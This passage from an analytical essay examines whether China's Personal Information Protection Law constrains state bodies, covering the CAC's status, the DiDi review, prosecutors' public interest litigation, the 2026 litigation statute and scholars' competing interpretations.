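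Horsley found evidence that the CAC is a state agency and evidence that it is a Party body. It issues rules, grants licences and imposes fines under its state name, and it usually publishes draft rules for comment as other regulators do. Its leaders also received state appointments, but these came after their Party posts were announced. The statutes that give the CAC its powers refer to it separately from "State Council departments". It did not publish its internal structure, its budget or the annual report on government information that the OGI Regulations require of agencies. Its website offered only two ways to challenge its conduct: a complaint about breaches of Party discipline or a letter to the director's mailbox.

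Horsley concluded that it was unclear whether the CAC could be legally responsible for mishandling personal information, as state organs can. Its staff could still face internal sanctions for leaks, because they count as public employees and are subject to Party discipline.

The few court cases Horsley found differ on whether citizens can sue local counterparts of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In 2019 a court in Harbin held that the city's counterpart was not an administrative organ and that citizens could not sue it. In 2020 a plaintiff sued the Shanghai counterpart over a request for government information. The Shanghai office had answered the request and apparently did not dispute that it was a proper defendant. The plaintiff lost because the information was not subject to disclosure.

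The Harbin ruling is more direct evidence because the court decided the question of status, which the Shanghai office seems not to have raised in its case. But both cases concerned local offices and came before the PIPL. Horsley found no lawsuit against the central CAC.

A State Council principle also supports treating the CAC as an agency. After the 2018 reorganisation, the Council told the Party's Central Propaganda Department that merged bodies should in principle count as administrative organs when they independently perform statutory administrative functions in their own names. Some scholars agree. The Administrative Litigation Law also covers organisations that act under authority from a law, and the PIPL gives the CAC such authority. A court would therefore have a respectable legal basis for hearing a case against the CAC. But the same staff may do Party and state work in the same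 office, and outsiders can't easily tell which they were doing when they handled someone's data.

#### The DiDi decision

Horsley's main example of the CAC's lack of accountability was its treatment of DiDi. On 2 July 2021, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion by selling shares in New York, the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. It then ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps. Horsley found no clear legal authority for the review, because the existing rules covered purchases of risky technology and not foreign share sales. Eight days after announcing the review, the CAC proposed rules that would cover such sales.

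The review lasted more than a year, although the normal limit was 45 days, or three and a half months in contested cases. The CAC then announced the fine in a short statement and answers to journalists' questions. It listed many violations but did not explain what had prompted the review, and it withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Horsley objected that this obscured the legal basis for the fine and gave other companies little guidance. She thought the delay and secrecy suggested that political concerns may have mattered more than data security.

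DiDi may well have misused its customers' data, but Horsley's criticism was about procedure. One of her complaints was that the CAC had not updated its enforcement rules after a 2021 reform strengthened the rights of people facing administrative penalties. That complaint is now out of date, because new rules on jurisdiction, evidence and enforcement took effect on 1 June 2023, according to Chen (2025) in the same Chambers guide. But the new rules are mainly relevant to the companies the CAC investigates, and they do not resolve whether someone could sue the CAC for leaking their data.

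### One disclosure, four handlers

Suppose a woman finds her name, identity number and medical diagnosis online. She never consented, and no law allowed the publication. The source might be an insurance company's customer list, a county bureau's list of people receiving disability benefits, a court judgment, or a CAC notice about a company that had leaked medical records.

| Remedy | Insurance company | County bureau | Court | CAC |
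|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hard to enforce | Yes, but hard to enforce |
| Outside authority that can order correction | Data protection regulator | Superior organ or data protection regulator | Mainly a higher court | Mainly its Party superiors |
| Fine under Article 66 | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Lawsuit | Civil | Administrative | No clear procedure | Uncertain |
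| Compensation | Yes | Yes, through administrative litigation | Doubtful | Uncertain |
| Punishment of individuals | Fines, criminal charges | Discipline, criminal charges | Discipline, criminal charges | State or Party discipline, criminal charges |

Her clearest route is against the insurer, which must pay for the harm unless it proves it was not at fault. Regulators can fine it whether or not she sues.

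She can seek an administrative appeal against the county bureau or sue it, and the bureau must prove that the disclosure was lawful. The normal time limit is six months, with a maximum of one year in some circumstances. The Supreme People's Court clarified both limits in rules that took effect on 1 May 2026, according to LexisNexis China's *SPC Issues Interpretation on Several Issues* (2026). If she wins, the bureau may have to compensate her, but its staff would normally face no more than discipline unless the disclosure was a crime.

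The court that published the judgment had a duty to protect her privacy. She can ask it to remove her details and complain to a higher court, but she can't bring an administrative lawsuit against it. Any remedy therefore depends largely on whether the judges are willing to correct their own mistake.

Under the PIPL, a person with a complaint against the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would take it to the departments that protect personal information, which the CAC itself coordinates. She could sue and argue that publishing a notice about a company's violations is a state function, but the CAC could cite the Harbin ruling in reply. A Party discipline complaint might get an official punished, but it would not in itself compensate her.

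### Horsley's proposals by 2026

Horsley wanted agencies to publish detailed rules on how they handle personal data, covering the legal basis, purpose and necessity of the handling, how people could see or correct their data, and what remedies they had. She also wanted agencies to release drafts of the rules for public comment. Article 7 of the final law requires handlers to disclose their rules and state the purpose, method and scope of handling, and Article 48 lets people ask for an explanation. But the PIPL does not expressly require an agency to publish the legal basis for each use of data, or why it considers that use necessary. Citizens would need those details to check whether a use of data complies with Article 34.

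Her proposal for published audits has made less progress. Article 54 does not require handlers to publish their audit results. In 2025 the CAC issued detailed audit rules, which Hao (2025) translated as *Administrative Measures for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits*. The rules require handlers with data on more than 10 million people to conduct an audit at least every two years. After a serious leak, regulators can order an outside audit and receive the report.

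Article 19 of those rules exempts state organs and other organisations that exercise public functions under laws and regulations. They still have their duty under the PIPL, because a departmental measure can't override a statute. But a state agency with a database covering a whole province doesn't have to follow the two-year schedule that applies to a shopping app of the same size.

Article 50 comes closest to the explicit legal tools Horsley asked for. It gives citizens a right to sue over refused requests, but it does not mention state organs or create a procedure for suing those outside the executive.

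In the 2021 DigiChina article, Horsley suggested a separate law on how state organs handle personal information. Chinese administrative law scholars had wanted the PIPL to name the Constitution as its basis, to strengthen protection against the state, and legislators had done so, but Horsley thought a separate law might matter more in practice. China does not appear to have passed one by 2026. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026 Comparisons* (2026) lists three fundamental laws (on cybersecurity, data security and personal information) and four key regulations. The 2025 regulations on government data sharing cover part of what a separate law might contain, but they mainly govern how departments exchange data and give citizens no comparable set of remedies.

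## What the record shows and how other scholars read it

Someone who wants to sue a government body over personal data has to know that it mishandled the data and be willing to challenge local officials. In public interest litigation, prosecutors act for the public instead of a particular victim, so neither is necessary. Horsley saw in 2021 that such cases could matter for personal data. According to China Justice Observer, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution office, issued a circular promoting them the day after the PIPL was promulgated.

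Prosecutors bring civil cases against companies and individuals, and administrative cases against government bodies that have broken the law or neglected their duties.

### A recommendation before a lawsuit

Prosecutors must send a government body a recommendation before they can sue it, and most cases end at that stage. The legislature has put this procedure in a dedicated statute, the Procuratorial Public Interest Litigation Law. It passed the law on 6 November 2026, effective 1 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on procuratorial public-interest litigation, effective 2027* (2026).

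Under the statute, prosecutors first investigate. If they find that an agency's unlawful conduct or inaction has harmed the public interest, they discuss this with the agency and then send it the recommendation, which gives their reasons, proposes corrections and sets a deadline. The agency must correct the problem by then and reply in writing. If it denies wrongdoing, it has 15 days to reply. Prosecutors normally have three months after the deadline, or 30 days after a denial, to check whether the problem persists. If it does, they must sue within another 30 days. They can ask the court to order the agency to do its duty, declare its conduct unlawful or annul its decision.

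Yang Huixin, a professor at the National Prosecutors College, told the newspaper Legal Daily that recommendations had resolved about 98% of administrative cases without a lawsuit. Prosecutors sent government bodies more than 868,000 recommendations between July 2015 and September 2025, with a "rectification response rate" of 98.5%, according to Xinhua's *China mulls refining scope, procedures for procuratorial public-interest litigation* (2026). These totals cover every field, including pollution and food safety.

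A high response rate does not prove that agencies changed much. The prosecutors who send the recommendations also judge the responses, and they have had reasons to favour high numbers. A former Beijing prosecutor told Legal Daily that some offices had brought unnecessary lawsuits because they treated the number of lawsuits as a measure of performance. A prosecutor in Chengdu said some agencies used to stall investigations by citing internal procedures. Still, a recommendation can help people faster than a judgment would, which matters especially if their bank details are on a government website.

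### What prosecutors have done about official data

A county agricultural bureau in Jiangxi province published information on farm machinery subsidies without removing the identification numbers, addresses, bank accounts and phone numbers of more than a thousand farmers. The local procuratorate recommended that the bureau fix this, and the bureau took the material down.

Jia found the case in a set of 11 that the Supreme People's Procuratorate published as models for other prosecutors. More than half were administrative cases, and the agencies always complied. Unlike the Jiangxi case, in which the bureau had mishandled the data itself, most involved a failure to supervise somebody else. In Zhejiang, for instance, prosecutors urged a market regulator to investigate two companies that had illegally obtained information on pregnant women from hospitals.

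In the ChinaFile interview *What's Behind China's Laws to Protect Privacy?*, Jia used the Jiangxi case to illustrate how the PIPL disciplines lower-level bodies. But the Supreme People's Procuratorate published the case in April 2021, four months before the PIPL passed, so the prosecutors must have relied on older rules. The case better supports Horsley's point that officials already had some enforceable duties over the records they held. In a similar case, which Zhenjiang prosecutors publicised in September 2022, a government body left identifying details in documents on its information disclosure page.

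A more recent case from Shanghai's Minhang district went further by changing who could see the data. Between July 2021 and March 2025, doctors and emergency workers sold funeral businesses more than 800 sets of information about people who had died and their families. Doctors could use shared keys to read death reports from across the city, and ambulance screens displayed relatives' contact details. In July 2025 prosecutors sent a recommendation to the district health commission. The commission punished the hospital and the doctors, tightened access to the disease control system and had unnecessary personal data removed from the ambulance screens, according to China Daily's *China intensifies crackdown on misuse of personal data* (2026).

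In this case, prosecutors got a government body to reduce the data its workers could see, which is close to the aim of the PIPL's rule on minimal collection. But the prosecutors were dealing with employees who sold data for profit. They did not question whether the city should keep a central database of deaths, and no senior official had an obvious interest in defending the ambulance screens.

The number of personal information cases rose quickly both before and after the PIPL took effect. The table combines figures Jia took from an official newspaper with a newer figure from China Daily.

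| Period | Public interest cases on personal information | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 147 | 12 |
| 2020 | 750 | 63 |
| 2021 | 2,276 | 190 |
| January to September 2022 | 5,188 | 576 |
| January to November 2025 | 4,086 | 371 |

All these figures include cases against companies and individuals, and none shows how many cases concerned state bodies. The increase therefore shows that prosecutors became much more active on personal data, but not that they became tougher on the government. The monthly average was about a third lower in 2025 than in 2022. Prosecutors may have become more selective, or the two sources may count cases differently.

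On 2 November 2026, the Supreme People's Procuratorate published eight more model cases to mark the PIPL's fifth anniversary. Its summary describes prosecutions of data traders, private detectives, people who published others' details to incite online abuse, and sellers of celebrities' travel plans. Three of the cases included civil public interest claims. The summary does not mention a state body as a defendant. In one case, prosecutors told the organisations where the data originated about weaknesses in their controls, and helped prompt an inspection that led to punishment for insiders. The new set differs strikingly from the 2021 set, partly because the earlier one contained only public interest cases and the new one is mainly about crime.

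### Personal data in the 2026 statute

The new litigation law may make it harder for prosecutors to pursue agencies over personal data. Article 3 lists ten fields for administrative cases, including the environment, food safety, workplace safety and telecom fraud. Personal information appears only in the list for civil cases, which covers handlers who unlawfully handle personal information and infringe many people's rights.

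Wei (2026), in *Procuratorial Public Interest Litigation Law*, compares the law's first two drafts. The October 2025 draft had one list of fields for both civil and administrative cases, which included personal information protection and ended with any other field provided by law. The June 2026 draft split the list, put personal information protection in the civil list and dropped the catch-all for other fields.

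The civil item closely follows the wording of Article 70 of the PIPL. Scholars had disagreed about whether Article 70 allowed lawsuits against agencies, and the new statute suggests that legislators understood the article to cover civil cases. Prosecutors could still argue that Article 70 gives them a separate power to sue agencies, or that a government body is a handler like any other. The second argument would be awkward, because Chinese law normally sends disputes over official acts to administrative litigation.

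Some cases against agencies could fit under other headings. The list for administrative cases includes the rights of children, women, older people and people with disabilities, so prosecutors could probably still act over a leak of pupils' records. The cases of the Jiangxi farmers and the bereaved families in Minhang don't clearly fit anything on the list. Prosecutors can make recommendations in other kinds of work, as they did in one of the 2026 model cases on online abuse, but an agency has less reason to comply if prosecutors can't follow up with a lawsuit.

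Under Article 14, prosecutors are not supposed to open a civil case if they can protect the public interest by pressing a government body to do its job. For personal data, the statute seems to require them to press the regulator first without clearly giving them the means to do so. Courts or the Supreme People's Procuratorate may resolve this after January 2027.

Legislators also dropped a sentence that would have made agencies prove they had used their powers lawfully. In the final text, prosecutors must prove the unlawful conduct and the harm, and the agency may offer evidence in reply. This could matter in a data case, because the agency usually has the best records of who used the data and why.

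### What court records can show

In August 2023 Jia searched China's national database of court decisions for the name of the PIPL. The search returned 165 entries. He classed 83 as criminal, 50 as civil, three as related to enforcement and one as administrative. The types of the other 28 are unclear.

A single administrative entry fits Horsley's doubts about the courts, but it is weak evidence of how often people sue agencies. The PIPL had been in force for less than two years, and Chinese courts don't publish every decision. Jia cites research on both the gaps in the database and the courts' retreat from earlier openness. If courts are less willing to publish decisions about the government, a search will miss the cases that matter most here. It will also miss judgments that rely on the OGI Regulations without mentioning the PIPL, as well as agencies that corrected a problem after a recommendation.

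The individual decisions show more about how judges weigh privacy against official policy. A Shandong court refused to order a pharmacy to delete a woman's data because local pandemic rules barred the pharmacy from deleting it. The Beijing High People's Court rejected an application to retry a claim against a residents' committee, a neighbourhood body that does much everyday work for the government. It reasoned that the Civil Code does not impose liability for handling personal information to protect the public interest. In both cases a public purpose was enough to defeat the claim, even though neither defendant was a government department.

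### Health codes in Henan and a police database in Shanghai

The Jiangxi bureau seems to have published the farmers' data by accident and had little reason to resist. Local officials in Henan, by contrast, misused data deliberately. Jia recounted in the ChinaFile interview that in 2022 they gave bank customers red health codes, which restricted people's movements, to stop them from travelling to protest after the banks froze their deposits.

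The PIPL was already in force, and the conduct is hard to reconcile with it. Officials could collect health and travel data to control disease, but disease control did not require them to mark healthy depositors as a risk. Article 34 should therefore have ruled this out, even if the officials' powers are read broadly.

After a public outcry, the authorities punished the people they considered directly responsible, including a member of Henan's Big Data Authority. According to Jyh-An Lee and Peng Zhou's study of facial recognition technology, *FRT Regulation in China* (2025), the authorities cited the law on discipline for public officials and the Communist Party's disciplinary rules. They do not seem to have based the punishments on the PIPL.

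In one sense this made little difference, since Article 68 of the PIPL also provides for discipline. But a formal finding under Article 34 would have established that an agency can't reuse health data to control protesters, and people elsewhere could have cited it. Disciplining the officials did not settle that question. The discipline also came after a national scandal, so most people can't count on it as a remedy.

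The Shanghai case is much less certain. In the summer of 2022, an anonymous seller advertised what they described as a Shanghai police database with records on about a billion people. News organisations reported the offer widely. The Shanghai police do not appear to have confirmed a leak publicly, and no penalty under the PIPL or any other law seems to be on public record.

If the leak was genuine, the exceptions for police work would not excuse it, because they cover notice, not security. Article 57 of the PIPL requires a handler to respond to a leak immediately and notify the data protection authorities. The handler must also tell the people affected, unless it can effectively prevent harm to them. Public silence would be hard to reconcile with that duty if millions of people's records were for sale. But the police might have reported the leak privately, and officials may have faced unannounced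 internal discipline.

### Tight rules for companies, latitude for the state

Lee and Zhou call China's regulation of facial recognition "asymmetric" because it restricts companies much more firmly than it restricts the state. They compare two law professors who objected to the technology.

Guo Bing sued a safari park in Hangzhou that began requiring visitors to scan their faces to enter after he had bought an annual pass. The first court found only a breach of contract, but in April 2021 an appeal court held the park liable for using his facial data without consent. State television and the Supreme People's Court presented the case as one of the year's leading cases.

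Lao Dongyan objected in 2019 to a plan to sort Beijing subway passengers by facial recognition. She argued that the transport authority could not decide this without a public hearing and that the system treated every passenger as a potential criminal. The social media platform Weibo suspended her account. The authority delayed the plan for nearly two years and then introduced the system at several stations in 2022. Passengers could voluntarily register their faces in return for faster entry.

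The comparison is suggestive, but Guo won a lawsuit while Lao made her case in public, so no court ruled on the subway system. Both disputes also began before the PIPL. Lao may also have had some effect, since the authority delayed the system and made it voluntary. The disputes are better evidence of official attitudes than of how judges would apply the PIPL to a transport authority.

Hotels are a more direct example of the asymmetry. A 2021 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court restricts their use of facial recognition, except where laws and regulations provide otherwise. Some local governments nevertheless require hotels to scan guests' faces with systems connected to police databases. In Hunan, the provincial police department's rules impose this requirement. Lee and Zhou expect local governments to defend such rules as necessary to fulfill a legal duty, such as registering guests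 under their real names.

That defence has a weakness, because a provincial police department can't issue the kind of law that Article 34 requires. A national law that requires hotels to check identity documents would not necessarily authorise face scans. But it is difficult to find someone who can make this argument and a court that will hear it.

### Where the scholars disagree

Rogier Creemers of Leiden finds no meaningful constraint on the state's use of data. The others largely agree about surveillance. Jia writes of "unreviewable exceptional zones", and Lee and Zhou note that the concept of public security has no clear limits. Horsley expects legal checks to develop in the routine work of government, a much narrower claim than expecting them to restrain the security services.

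Creemers and Jia differ more over routine work. In the Minhang case, prosecutors pressed a health commission into changing its systems, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that nothing constrains any state body. The case is compatible with Creemers's view if a meaningful constraint has to limit what the state as a whole can collect. Much of the apparent conflict between the two scholars therefore depends on what counts as a "meaningful" constraint.

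Scholars disagree about the government's liability under the PIPL. Lee and Zhou write that a violation by the government leads only to administrative liability, which depends on agencies correcting themselves. Horsley thought people should be able to seek compensation from administrative organs, and Article 69 of the PIPL makes no exception for state bodies. Lee and Zhou's claim therefore goes too far as a reading of the law. It may be more accurate about practice, but the court database is too incomplete to be sure.

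Jia also explains why the central leadership would want a law that applies to officials. Jia thinks its most important motive was to win public support by protecting people from data abuse. Other accounts leave this out and emphasise the digital economy, China's influence abroad and national security, which Jia accepts also mattered. On this view, the leadership adopted privacy law to help maintain the surveillance state. It can present itself as a guardian against criminals, greedy companies and careless local governments, and so draw attention away from its own surveillance.

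Much of his evidence comes from official media and model cases. In 2018 Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, suggested that Chinese people were willing to trade privacy for convenience. State television replied that users had no real choice and called for stronger rules. In 2021 state television exposed businesses secretly using facial recognition, and within weeks a Shenzhen procuratorate formed a unit to inspect shops. A People's Daily commentary on Guo's case acknowledged that state organs as well as companies infringed people's personal information.

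This evidence shows convincingly how the leadership wanted people to see the law, but less conclusively why the leadership passed it, since officials would probably describe almost any law as a service to the people. But Jia told ChinaFile that the Party readily boasts of geopolitical goals in its documents where these are relevant, and that official documents about the PIPL scarcely mention them. That counts against foreign influence as the main motive, but less against domestic security, which officials have more reason to leave unstated.

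The same interviewer asked Jia the question in Horsley's title. He replied that the law's section on state organs was fairly abstract and left much to implementation. Horsley had made a similar point about the draft. Jia said that state bodies had sometimes faced discipline, often for accidentally publishing private information. He guessed that the drafters had also wanted enforcement against more serious abuses, and he attributed the early pattern to institutional and political caution.

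Jia and Horsley agree on most of the facts. Horsley focuses more on the legal tools that citizens might come to use, while Jia focuses more on the leadership's reasons for allowing them. The difference matters most when a citizen's complaint would embarrass the central government. Under Jia's theory, the authorities will protect people from a county bureau but not from a national surveillance programme, whereas Horsley's hopes depend partly on courts and agencies applying the rules even when no leader has asked them to.
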